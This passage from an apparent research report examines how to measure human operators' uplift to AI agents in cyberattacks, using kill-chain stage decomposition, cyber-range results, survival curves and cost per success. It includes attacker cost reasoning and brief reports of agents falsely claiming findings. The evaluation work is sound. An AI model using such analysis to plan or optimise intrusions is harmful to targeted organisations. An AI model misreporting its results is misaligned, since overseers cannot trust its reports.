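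In sessions with errors, failed tests or similar trouble, verified success was also higher for experts (15 percent) than for novices (4 percent). Novices abandoned 19 percent of these sessions with no code written, compared with 5 to 7 percent for everyone else. This is consistent with the idea that experts add more to an agent because they correct more of its errors.

The analysis is observational. Anthropic compared sessions with the same type of work, estimated value, month, subject and broad occupation group, but experts may still have chosen tasks they knew Claude would handle well. The expertise rating is a more serious problem because it comes from the same transcript as the outcome. One sign of expertise was whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a session that went badly could make its user look like a novice. Another was what the user asked Claude to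 verify. A user who asks for tests looks more expert and also produces the evidence that verified success requires.

A session's result can affect the user's expertise rating when the rating is based on that same session. Looser measures of success reduce this problem. The rate of at least partial success was 77 percent for novices and 91 or 92 percent for intermediate and higher users, which is a smaller relative difference than stricter measures show, but still a clear one. Rating expertise from a user's earlier sessions would be better, because the current result could not affect the rating.

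Even a perfect version of this study would estimate only how pHA varies with expertise, which is b2 + b3 in the regression. It would therefore show how the operator effect changes with expertise on a given set of tasks. To tell whether uplift shrinks or grows with expertise, the study would also need people working without Claude.

### Whether expertise stops mattering or moves to harder targets

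The coding results seem to conflict with RAND's re-test, in which Sperisen and colleagues solved every challenge using prompts that contained no meaningful security knowledge. This could be because each RAND challenge had a fixed goal and an objective test of success, whereas in a typical coding session the user made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do. When a simple prompt is enough, as in the re-test, an expert has no advantage over a novice using the same agent.

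As agents improve, they may learn to choose good approaches and judge their results correctly on every kind of target, so that operator expertise stops mattering. Alternatively, expertise may keep mattering on harder targets, where agents still choose poor approaches or misjudge their results. In either case, experts would lose their lead on today's easier challenges. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) suggests that leading agents may now solve easy and mid-level challenges of two of the largest types from start to finish, which is compatible with either prediction.

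Two findings suggest that the operator's expertise affects the result. In Wiz Research and Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, agents attempting ten realistic web challenges were highly proficient with clear direction but less effective and more expensive without it. 0ca noted that the top human team at NeuroGrid completed three challenges that no AI team solved. Both results come from 2025 models, and newer agents may need less direction.

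In Anthropic's data, which cover a slightly later period, success rates rose over seven months both for people in software occupations and for everyone else, but the gap between them in sessions that produced code stayed at about five percentage points. The estimated value of the average task rose by 27 percent over the same months. People may have moved on to harder work as the agent improved, which could have kept the overall gap constant even if it was shrinking on each task. But occupation is a crude measure of expertise, and a more valuable task isn't necessarily harder.

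Researchers need to compare novices and experts using successive agents on targets of different difficulty to test the predictions against each other. The table shows experts' hypothetical lead over novices, in percentage points, when both have the agent.

| Targets | Current agent | Better agent, if expertise stops mattering | Better agent, if expertise moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
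| Medium | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Hard | 0 | 0 | 20 |

With the current agent, experts have no lead on the hard targets because nearly everyone fails. A better agent makes those targets feasible, and they are the only ones on which the predictions differ. Researchers who reused the same medium challenges every year would measure the lead falling from 20 points to zero and might wrongly conclude that expertise no longer mattered on any target.

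Each round of testing should therefore keep some old challenges and add new, unpublished ones that the latest agent, working alone, solves about half the time. If experts do no better than non-experts on several successive sets of new challenges, in studies large enough to detect a difference, that would be good evidence that expertise no longer matters for that kind of attack.

Researchers would also need to give participants the same security test without AI in every round. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* warns that beginners who get flags from a model may learn very little. If experts in later rounds have as many years of experience but know less, their lead could shrink even though knowledge is as useful as before.

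## Dividing credit across the stages of an attack

An operator's expertise may matter at one stage of an attack and hardly at all at the others. Security researchers often describe an attack as a kill chain, a sequence of stages in which each makes the next possible. The names and number of stages vary, but a common version has five.

| Stage | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Learn what the target consists of and where it may be weak |
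| Initial access | Gain a first foothold inside it |
| Privilege escalation | Gain more rights than the foothold came with |
| Lateral movement | Reach other machines on the network |
| Objective | Reach the target state, such as control of a named machine |

### Multiplying the stage rates

A stage's conditional rate is the share of attempts reaching that stage that also pass it. If every successful attempt has to pass every stage, the overall success rate p is the product of the conditional rates, and its logarithm is their sum:

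p = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₖ

log p = log s₁ + log s₂ + … + log sₖ

Suppose an attack has three stages, and an operator improves only the middle one.

| | Initial access | Privilege escalation | Lateral movement | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.216 |
| With operator | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| Ratio | 1 | 2.5 | 1 | 2.5 |

The operator multiplies the success rate by 2.5, and the whole gain comes from privilege escalation. The operator may still have approved commands and suggested ideas in the other two stages without changing their success rates. Similarly, the approval gates in the GTG-1002 campaign show where its operators acted, which may differ from the stages where they affected the outcome.

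If the operator improves several stages, logarithms divide the whole gain among them. Suppose the success rates rise to 0.95 for initial access, 0.60 for privilege escalation and 0.90 for lateral movement, so that overall success is 0.513. Privilege escalation then accounts for 80 percent of the gain in log success, lateral movement for 14 percent and initial access for 6 percent. Gains in percentage points don't add up this way. Improving only privilege escalation would add 21.6 points, only lateral movement 2.7 and only initial access 1.2. These sum to 25.5, but improving all three stages adds 29.7, and the other 4.2 points come from combining the improvements. Logarithms fail when an agent never passes a stage, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. Researchers can then report that the operator made it possible to pass a stage the agent never passed alone.

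A gain can also appear at a later stage than the action that caused it. An operator who notes an old password during reconnaissance may raise the success rate for lateral movement hours later. The decomposition then correctly shows which obstacle the operator helped overcome, but not when the operator helped.

### How a bottleneck makes small contributions decisive

Raising one stage's rate from s to s + d, with the others unchanged, adds p × d / s to overall success, so the same improvement adds more when s is smaller. In the example, raising the agent's rate at privilege escalation by five percentage points adds 3.6 points to its overall success, compared with 1.2 points for the same improvement at initial access. Perfecting every stage except privilege escalation would raise overall success only to 0.30, because 70 percent of attempts would still fail there.

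The effect is stronger when the bottleneck is narrower. If the agent passed privilege escalation only 1 percent of the time, it would succeed in 0.7 percent of attacks. An operator who raised that rate to 6 percent, perhaps with a single suggestion, would multiply successful intrusions by six. Aguirre and colleagues therefore recommend focusing measurement on bottleneck tasks, where a little uplift could quickly increase the number of successful attacks.

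An operator's small contributions can also matter when no step is a bottleneck, if there are enough of them. An agent that passes each of 32 steps 96 percent of the time completes the chain in 27 percent of attempts. If an operator halved the failure rate at every step, the agent would complete it in 52 percent. No step accounts for more than about 3 percent of that gain, so an ablation that removed the operator from one step at a time would make the operator look almost useless.

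*AgentCyberRange*, a benchmark by researchers at Fudan University, suggests which stage limited one agent more in mid-2026. Its tasks on real web applications involve finding a weak point and then exploiting it. *AgentCyberRange* reports that GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex scaffold solved 16.1 percent of these tasks when given only the application's address, and 33.0 percent when given more concrete hints. If the hints fully replaced the finding stage and didn't help with exploitation, the agent succeeded at exploitation 33 percent of the time and at finding about 49 percent (0.161 / 0.33). Exploitation would then be the harder stage for this agent, whereas the agents that Lin and colleagues tested on a university network mainly had trouble knowing where to look.

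The 49 percent estimate could be too high or too low. Weaknesses that an agent finds unaided are probably easier to exploit than average, in which case it found fewer than 49 percent. But the most detailed hints also named the type of weakness, which would help with exploitation too, and allowing for that raises the estimate. The benchmark's intermediate level gives only the location, so it is better suited to separating discovery from exploitation.

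### Different attempts reach the late stages

The conditional rates from ordinary runs can be misleading, because an operator who helps at an early stage changes which attempts reach the later ones. For example, if half the targets are easy and half are hard, and the operator's only effect is to get the agent into more of the hard ones, then hard targets will make up a larger share of the attempts that reach the later stages.

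| | Initial access, agent alone | Initial access, with operator | Privilege escalation, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy targets | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Hard targets | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

In 100 attempts, the agent alone gets into 50 targets and escalates its privileges on 37 of them, or 74 percent. With the operator, it gets into 80 and escalates on 43, or 54 percent. The rate falls by 20 points because hard targets make up 44 percent of those the agent enters with the operator, up from 10 percent without. The operator has no effect on the privilege escalation stage itself.

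Time limits cause a similar problem. *Cybersecurity AI* describes 23 matches in which teams of agents running on Claude Sonnet 4 attacked each other's machines while defending their own. Of the 46 teams, 13 gained initial access and only one of those escalated its privileges, so the success rate among teams that reached each stage fell from 28 to 8 percent. Privilege escalation may well have been harder for these agents, but matches lasted only 15 minutes, so an agent that broke in near the end had little time left, and the opposing team was also trying to repair the machine. An operator who only sped up initial access would probably have raised the privilege escalation rate as well.

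### Starting every condition from the same checkpoint

One remedy is to save a copy of the target at the start of a stage and begin every attempt from that copy, with and without the operator. In the example with easy and hard targets, if all 100 attempts start just after initial access, privilege escalation succeeds 50 percent of the time in both conditions. This correctly shows that the operator has no effect on this stage.

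Multiplying such averages together can give the wrong overall success rate. The agent alone passes each of the two stages on half of all targets, which would suggest an overall rate of 25 percent. The actual rate is 37 percent, because the targets it gets into tend to be the ones on which it can also escalate. Multiplying the two stage rates for each target first, which gives 0.72 for easy targets and 0.02 for hard ones, and then averaging the results gives the right answer.

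Starting an agent at a checkpoint also discards what an attacker would have learned on the way there, such as which machines matter, which passwords have turned up and what has already failed. The agent has to rediscover this, so its success rate may be too low. The rate may instead be too high, because the agent starts with its full budget, an uncluttered memory and a target on which nobody has yet set off an alarm.

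Researchers can supply the missing knowledge as notes from an earlier successful run, using the same notes for every condition. Testing the same checkpoint with and without the notes would show how much the knowledge helps. Researchers can also give an agent the full record of the earlier run, but a human operator would need time to read it. If the record came from the agent's own work, it may also suit the agent better than the person.

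Sperisen and colleagues saw an agent build on another model's progress. The agent was in effect starting from an unrecorded checkpoint, so its result could not be compared with a run from the beginning.

### Randomising who handles each stage

Another remedy is to run the whole attack and randomise which stages the operator takes part in. With three stages, there are eight possible combinations. Researchers assign each attempt to one of them in advance and compare overall success. An attempt that fails at initial access counts as a failure whatever its assignment for the later stages, so no attempts drop out of the comparison.

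This design wastes some assignments on stages that the attempt never reaches. Researchers can avoid this by randomising the assignment for each stage only when an attempt reaches it, much as Sawarni and colleagues randomise whether someone reviews a decision. Attempts that reach a stage under the same conditions are then comparable on average across assignments. The result applies to the kind of attempts that reach that stage, which may be mostly those on easy targets.

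A third design randomises the hand-over point. The agent starts alone, and the operator joins before a randomly chosen stage and stays until the end. With the rates from the first example, the results would be:

| Operator joins before | Overall success |
|---|---|
| Initial access | 0.54 |
| Privilege escalation | 0.54 |
| Lateral movement | 0.216 |
| Never joins | 0.216 |

Success falls only when the operator arrives too late for privilege escalation, so that is the stage where the operator's help matters. This design needs four conditions instead of eight, and a little over 30 independent attempts in each would give an 80 percent chance of detecting this particular drop. It cannot show whether an operator who helped at only the first and last stages would improve success. The hand-over itself may also reduce success, since an operator who joins late has to catch up. That reduction would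 be mistaken for the value of the operator's earlier help unless every operator receives the same briefing and has time to read it.

### Onboarding and execution uplift in RAND's trial

RAND's trial offers some evidence about the stages of an attack, although it tested chatbots rather than agents. Novices had larger gains on the opening questions, which Aguirre and colleagues call "onboarding" uplift. They contrast this with "execution" uplift, a boost across all the tasks.

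It can be hard to tell whether AI helps people only at the first stage or at every stage. Suppose people without AI solve each of four questions 40 percent of the time when they reach it. The table gives the share of all people who solve each question if AI raises that rate to 60 percent on the first question only, and if it does so on all four.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
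|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| AI helps only on the first question | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| AI helps on every question | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.13 |

In both cases, uplift measured in percentage points is smaller on the last question than on the first, because few people get that far. With onboarding uplift alone, the AI group is 1.5 times as likely to have solved each question, but with execution uplift, that ratio grows from 1.5 on the first question to about 5 on the last. A result stated only in percentage points therefore can't establish that the help came early.

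Selection could also hide execution uplift. If AI keeps some novices from giving up, the AI group will have more weak participants at the later questions, which lowers its success rate there. Researchers could check for this by randomly assigning some participants from both groups to start at a later question, with the earlier ones already solved.

Which safeguards are useful depends on whether AI uplift comes mainly from onboarding or execution. If most of it is onboarding, a developer might prevent much of it by refusing to help people who are just starting. Aguirre and colleagues advise developers to avoid enabling new would-be attackers, and they also advise companies to prepare for attackers who persist longer. Execution uplift would call for safeguards at every stage. The two kinds of uplift are harder to separate when an agent carries out the whole chain, since onboarding then means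 little more than installing the agent.

### How far agents get on AISI's cyber ranges

The UK AI Security Institute publishes the most detailed results on attacks with many steps. The Last Ones, its simulated corporate network, has about 20 machines and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours to complete. Attempts on it and on the industrial range Cooling Tower begin after the attacker has gained access to the network, so they leave out initial access, one of the hardest stages to study. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens.

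| Range | Model | Full completions |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
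| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

People set the goal and provided the network access but did not steer the agents, so these are estimates of pA. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the agents received only the objective on Zero Energy. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. AISI thinks a person steering the agent could improve results, but it did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

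Steps completed and full completions give different impressions of the same runs. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the first version of Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. Three of its ten runs finished, so the other seven must have averaged about 18 steps, more than half the total, without achieving the intrusion.

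If an agent gets stuck partway through an attack, its abilities at later stages can go unseen. The first version of Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower in the part that resembles an ordinary office network. AISI points out that this does not show the model is bad at attacking the industrial equipment beyond it. An operator who got the model past the office network might have decided the outcome or made no difference, depending on what the model could have done next.

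It can also be unclear why an agent stalls. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2, a freely downloadable model, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of The Last Ones and then stalled. AISI could not tell from the steps alone whether the model lacked the skill for the next step or could not sustain a long plan. Starting a fresh copy of the model from a checkpoint just before the obstacle would help distinguish the two. If the copy got past it, the difficulty would lie in the long sequence of steps before it, and an operator could fix that just by restarting the agent with good notes. If the copy still failed, the operator would probably have to supply the missing skill.

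The two Astra models completed Zero Energy on every attempt, so an operator could not have raised their success rate at any stage they had to pass. However, Zorz reports that a configuration error in the range let them reach protected internal services without first compromising the outward-facing machines. The perfect completion rate therefore applies only to the rest of the attack, and the models' success rate at the stage they could skip is still unknown.

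### Shortcuts and unequal steps

The product formula assumes a single route. AISI did not plant a route into Zero Energy, so the models had to find their own, and real networks usually have several. Suppose that 30 of 100 attempts pass privilege escalation and 24 of those succeed, while another 10 succeed with a stolen administrator password that makes escalation unnecessary. Dividing all 34 successes by the 30 attempts that passed the stage gives an impossible success rate of 113 percent.

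Attackers can reorder stages, for example by moving to a second machine first and escalating their privileges there. Researchers can allow for this by defining stages as states that every route must pass through, such as "controls at least one machine inside the network", rather than as techniques. They can also multiply the stage success rates separately for each route and add the results, counting each attempt under the route it took. If an operator notices a stolen password that opens another route, overall success rises but the agent gets no better at escalation, so the credit belongs to the choice of route.

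Some contributions connect stages rather than belonging to any one of them. Anthropic notes that MITRE ATT&CK does not yet cover actions such as autonomously orchestrating a kill chain or deciding in real time where to move next. A scaffold that carries findings from one stage to the next could raise several conditional rates at once. Assigning credit only within stages would attribute those gains to whoever was working on each stage rather than to the scaffold.

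Counting steps is a poor substitute for estimating these rates, because steps are not equal units of progress. In The Last Ones, an operator who moves every run from step 5 to step 15 adds ten steps but no intrusions, while one who moves every run from step 31 to step 32, the last step, makes every attack succeed. Two agents can also have the same average of 16 steps when one always stops halfway and the other finishes half of its runs and completes no steps in the rest.

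AISI marks milestones along the attack's 32 steps, and the last milestone, M9, is full network takeover, according to The Decoder. Milestones are easier to interpret than raw steps, but the distances between them can still vary greatly. Researchers could weight each stage by how long it takes a human expert, or by how often a reference agent fails there. If each stage in the first example is weighted by the negative logarithm of the agent's conditional success rate, privilege escalation makes up 79 percent of the attack's difficulty, lateral movement 15 percent and initial access 7 percent (with rounding). Counting the stages equally would give each a third. The logarithmic weights describe difficulty for that agent only, and a person attacking the same network might find initial access hardest.

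## Time to compromise and cost per success

Both Astra models completed Zero Energy on every attempt, but GPT-6.2 Astra was much faster. According to Constantin, GPT-6 Astra's median solve took 42.6 hours, while GPT-6.2 Astra needed about five. When an agent nearly always succeeds with or without an operator, evaluators can still measure how the operator affects time and cost.

*Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation* (McQueen, Boyer and colleagues, 2005) defines time to compromise as the time an attacker needs to gain a given level of privilege on part of a system. In the model, this time depends on the attacker's skill. If an attacker has to wait for a new flaw to appear, the formula gives about 21 days for an expert and 193 for a novice, who can exploit far fewer of the flaws. McQueen and colleagues acknowledged that they had not validated some of their assumptions.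 An experiment can measure the time directly, from the start of an attempt until it reaches the target state.

### Attempts that run out of time

Censoring occurs when an attempt reaches the time limit without success. Researchers then know only that success would have taken longer than the limit. The table gives hypothetical times for six people attacking the same target with an eight-hour limit. It shows each person's time both with and without an agent, although researchers could not observe both in practice.

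| Person | Hours without the agent | Hours with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 2 |
| C | Unsolved at 8 | 5 |
| D | Unsolved at 8 | 6 |
| E | Unsolved at 8 | 7 |
| F | Unsolved at 8 | Unsolved at 8 |

The agent halves the time for A and B, the only two people who succeed both with and without it. The average time per successful attempt still rises from 3 hours to 4.2 hours, because C, D and E succeed only with the agent and take longer.

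The error can also go the other way. Suppose two people need four hours with or without AI, and AI gives the answer to two others, who would not have finished without it and now finish in one hour. The average time among those who finish falls from 4 hours to 2.5, an apparent 1.6-fold speed-up, although the first two people became no faster.

In RAND's trial, Aguirre and colleagues found that AI sped up novices 2.2-fold and technical participants 1.4-fold. These figures could be biased because they cover only people who completed a challenge. AI also seemed to raise completion more among novices, so the mix of people who finished may have changed more in that group. That could explain some of the difference between the two figures.

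The same risk applies to the finding that weaker AI teams at NeuroGrid were 12.5 percent slower than comparable human-only teams. Hack The Box calculated speed from the teams that solved each challenge, and SecurityBrief reports that AI sometimes helped weaker teams solve more of them. Extra solves that came late could produce this gap even if AI slowed no team down.

### Survival curves and restricted mean time

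A survival curve includes failed attempts by plotting the share of all attempts still unsolved at each moment. Without the agent, the curve for the six people falls from 100 percent to 83 percent at hour two and 67 percent at hour four, then stays flat. With the agent, it reaches 17 percent by hour seven.

Some attempts end early, for example because of a power cut. The Kaplan–Meier estimator, the standard method for drawing the curve, counts such an attempt as unsolved until it stops and then leaves it out. This works only if the reason for stopping had nothing to do with how the attempt was going. People who give up were probably doing badly, so researchers should count their attempts as unsolved until the time limit. The same applies to an agent that decides it has finished after 20 minutes of a ten-hour test.

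Royston and Parmar (2013), in *Restricted mean survival time*, describe a way to reduce the curve to one number, the average time up to a chosen limit, which equals the area under the curve up to that limit. If every attempt runs until it succeeds or reaches the eight-hour limit, this is a simple average in which each unsolved attempt counts as eight hours. The six people average 6.3 hours without the agent and 4.8 with it, a saving of 1.5 hours.

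Restricted means can make a speed-up look much smaller. Suppose 20 percent of novices finish without AI, in 4.4 hours on average, and 38 percent finish with it, in 2 hours. Those who finish are 2.2 times faster with AI, but the restricted mean falls only from 7.3 hours to 5.7, because most people in both groups reach the eight-hour limit without finishing. The saving also depends on the limit, so researchers should choose it before they see the results. With a four-hour limit, the saving for the six people in the table would be half an hour.

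A token budget censors attempts just as a time limit does. The Decoder describes a study by Lyptus Research in which GPT-5.3 Codex, with a budget of two million tokens, could handle tasks that take a human expert 3.1 hours. With ten million tokens, it could handle tasks that take an expert 10.5 hours. Researchers can plot survival curves against tokens or dollars instead of hours.

### When hazard ratios mislead

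Medical researchers often summarise two survival curves with a hazard ratio. For an intrusion, the hazard is the chance of success in the next hour among attempts that have not yet succeeded, and the hazard ratio is the hazard in one condition divided by the hazard in the other. *How hazard ratios can mislead and why it matters in practice* (Dumas and Stensrud, 2025) shows that this ratio usually changes over time, because the two groups stop being comparable once some members have had the event.

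Suppose half the targets are easy and half are hard. Each hour, the agent alone has a 40 percent chance of getting into an easy target and a 5 percent chance of getting into a hard one. Adding an operator doubles both chances.

| Hour | Hazard, agent alone | Hazard, with operator | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.5% | 45.0% | 2.0 |
| 2 | 18.5% | 22.7% | 1.2 |
| 3 | 15.0% | 13.3% | 0.9 |

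The operator still doubles the agent's chance of success on every target in the third hour, but seems by then to be holding the agent back. This is because most of the easy targets have already been compromised in the attempts with an operator, so nearly all the remaining ones are on hard targets. The survival curves correctly show the operator's benefit, with 63 percent of attempts having succeeded after three hours with the operator and 46 percent without.

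A hazard ratio is not a speed-up factor. *Assessment of proportional hazard assumption in aggregate data*, a review of clinical trials, includes one with a hazard ratio of 0.48, suggesting that the treatment roughly halved the hazard. But the restricted mean rose from 4.9 to 7.2 months, well short of double.

Not all statisticians want to abandon the hazard ratio. *Revisiting the hazards of hazard ratios through simulations and case studies* re-examines the criticisms. In their reply, Dumas and Stensrud accept that the hazard ratio is close to the ratio of overall success rates when the event is rare. It might therefore suit a test in which few attempts succeed, but not one in which nearly all do, where researchers most need a measure of time.

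### Cost per success

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, define the expected cost of one correct solution as

cost per success = expected cost per attempt / success rate

If attempts are independent, an agent with a success rate of 0.40 needs an average of 2.5 attempts to succeed. At $5 a run, each success costs an average of $12.50. If adding $60 of operator time to each run raises the success rate to 0.55, the average cost per success rises to $65 / 0.55, or about $118.

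The operator raises the success rate by more than a third but makes the average success over nine times as expensive. Each additional success the operator produces costs $400 ($60 / 0.15), while an attacker with plenty of targets can get another one for an average of $12.50 by running the agent again without the operator. An attacker with only one chance at a particular target doesn't have that option, so the operator is worth paying for if a success is worth more than $400 to the attacker.

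The operator can also pay off when failure is expensive. If each failed attempt causes a loss of F, for example by alerting the defenders, the cost per success is

[cost per attempt + (1 − success rate) × F] / success rate

In this example, the two options cost the same when F is $155. Above that, the operator lowers the cost per success. Wiz Research and Irregular likewise recommend cost per success for attackers who can retry without consequence, target many systems and need only occasional success. They note that this measure leaves out the cost of building the agent and paying a person to work with it.

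Cost per success must include the cost of failed attempts, which are often more expensive than successful ones. *Baselines Before Architecture* (2026) found that OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5 spent an average of $0.15 on a hacking task it solved and $0.51 on one it failed. The average over all runs was $0.27, which implies that about two thirds succeeded and that each success cost about $0.40 with failures included. The gap was wider with GPT-5.5, which averaged $0.44 on tasks it solved and $3.47 on tasks it failed.

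Extra spending lowers the cost per success only if it raises the success rate by a larger factor than it raises the cost. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) describes a scaffold that made 18 percent more calls to its model on a test network but compromised four machines instead of two, so each machine cost less. In *Baselines Before Architecture*, adding a detailed security prompt to Codex raised the cost per task by 19 percent and lowered the share of tasks solved at least once in two passes from 78 to 65 percent, so each success cost more.

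By this rule, the operator in the example can cost at most $1.88 per run ($5 × 0.375) without raising the cost per success. At $60 an hour, that pays for just under two minutes of the operator's time.

An average cost per success may not show that the agent never solves some targets. The $12.50 average is still the right figure for someone who tries each target once, but someone who wants to get into one of the unsolved targets could spend any amount without success.

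### Elapsed time, operator attention and computing cost

Elapsed time, operator attention and computing cost can vary independently. An operator might spend only ten minutes on a run that takes four hours. Anthropic explains that Claude's speed in one Hack The Box contest came partly from running several copies at once on different challenges. This shortens the elapsed time but doesn't reduce the computing cost of solving each challenge.

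Elapsed time matters most to defenders, who have to notice an intrusion before it is complete. Attention matters most to attackers with few skilled people, and it is the hardest of the three to measure. In a trial of AI coding tools, METR (2026) found that its records of time spent were unreliable for developers who ran several agents at once. Some developers also worked on unrelated tasks while they waited for an agent.

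In a separate analysis of 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its staff, METR measured human time by dividing the day into ten-minute windows and counting each window in which a person typed at least one message. If someone wrote to four agents in the same window, it counted as ten minutes, not forty. An intrusion study could do the same, although it would miss time an operator spent reading without typing.

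Dividing one operator's time among many agents changes the earlier calculation. Under the table's assumptions, every run lasts an hour and the operator divides that hour equally among the runs. With less time per run, the operator may be just as effective or may help less.

| Agents per operator | Operator cost per run | Cost per success if the rate stays at 0.55 | Success rate if help thins out | Cost per success if help thins out |
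|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $60.00 | $118.18 | 0.55 | $118.18 |
| 10 | $6.00 | $20.00 | 0.50 | $22.00 |
| 32 | $1.88 | $12.50 | 0.45 | $15.28 |
| 60 | $1.00 | $10.91 | 0.42 | $14.29 |

If the operator stays fully effective, supervision matches the unsupervised agent's $12.50 per success at 32 agents and costs less beyond that. If the operator helps each run less as agents are added, as in the last two columns, supervision never becomes cheaper. An hour of the operator's time still produces more when it covers more agents. It adds 0.15 successes with one agent and 1.2 with 60, or 0.02 per run. An operator supervising 60 agents would therefore look almost useless in a trial that measured only the effect per run.

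Most trials give each person one task at a time, and METR suspects this design understates what AI can add. Among seven METR staff, the person with the largest estimated time savings averaged at least 2.3 main agents at once, compared with 1.05 to 1.5 for the others. Seven people are too few to establish that the extra agents caused the savings. Randomly assigning operators to supervise 1, 10 or 60 agents would be a better test.

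### What ARTEMIS found and what it cost

Lin and colleagues gave actual costs for the agents and the ten professionals in their test on a live university network of about 8,000 machines. They ran ARTEMIS in two configurations, one with GPT-5 throughout and the other with a mixture of models. They scored each finding on its severity and technical complexity.

The mixed-model configuration came second overall, with 9 valid findings out of 11 submitted (82 percent). It cost $59 an hour, about the same as a professional. The study's abstract reports that "certain ARTEMIS variants" cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional, but the $18 figure is for the other configuration, which came seventh.

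The table adds an approximate cost per valid finding, based on ten hours of work at the hourly rates.

| | Score | Findings submitted | Valid | Cost per hour | Cost per valid finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top professional | 111.4 | 13 | 13 | $60 | $46 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 95.2 | 11 | 9 | $59 | $66 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 53.2 | 11 | 6 | $18 | $30 |
| Average professional | 61.2 | 7.1 | 6.9 | $60 | $87 |

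The cheaper agent has the lowest cost per valid finding. The better agent's cost is lower than the average professional's but not the top professional's. These figures somewhat favour the agents. The $18 excludes the researcher who watched every run, and even at $20 an hour, a full-time watcher would more than double the cheaper agent's cost. The professionals' $60 an hour is an average salary, whereas the study actually paid each of them a flat $2,000.

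False positives also add to the cost per success, because someone has to check them. About 97 percent of the professionals' submissions were valid, compared with 82 and 55 percent for the two ARTEMIS configurations. In one case, ARTEMIS reported that a default password had worked when the site had only sent it back to the login page. A person looking at the screen would have noticed the failed login immediately.

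ARTEMIS also had trouble with graphical interfaces. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw that gave control of Windows machines through a graphical remote-access tool. ARTEMIS reported lesser problems with the same tool and moved on. Its reliance on text commands helped elsewhere. No professional got into one old server, because modern browsers refused to load its page, but both ARTEMIS configurations did. ARTEMIS could also pursue up to eight leads in parallel, while one strong professional noted a vulnerable server and never went back to it.

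Lin and colleagues deliberately excluded semi-autonomous tools, so the study doesn't report the cost of a person directing an agent. A professional who spent a few minutes checking ARTEMIS's claims and handling the graphical tools might have improved the results a lot for very little money. The ten-hour limit also cut off slower work, since penetration tests usually last one or two weeks. The researchers did not attempt significance tests because they had so few participants.

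The agents in the study ran on models from 2025, and costs have changed since. In RAND's re-test, Sperisen and colleagues spent less than $20 in total on all the challenges. *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 cost $3.63 per confirmed finding in a specialised scaffold and $8.26 without it. The difference is partly because the model made up more findings without the scaffold. Both tests used deliberately vulnerable systems, so their costs aren't comparable with those measured on a working university network.

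Better agents also reduce the amount worth spending on an operator. If the $5 agent succeeded 80 percent of the time alone, even a perfect operator could raise its success rate only by a quarter, to 100 percent. That operator could cost at most $1.25 a run, or 75 seconds at $60 an hour, without raising the cost per success.
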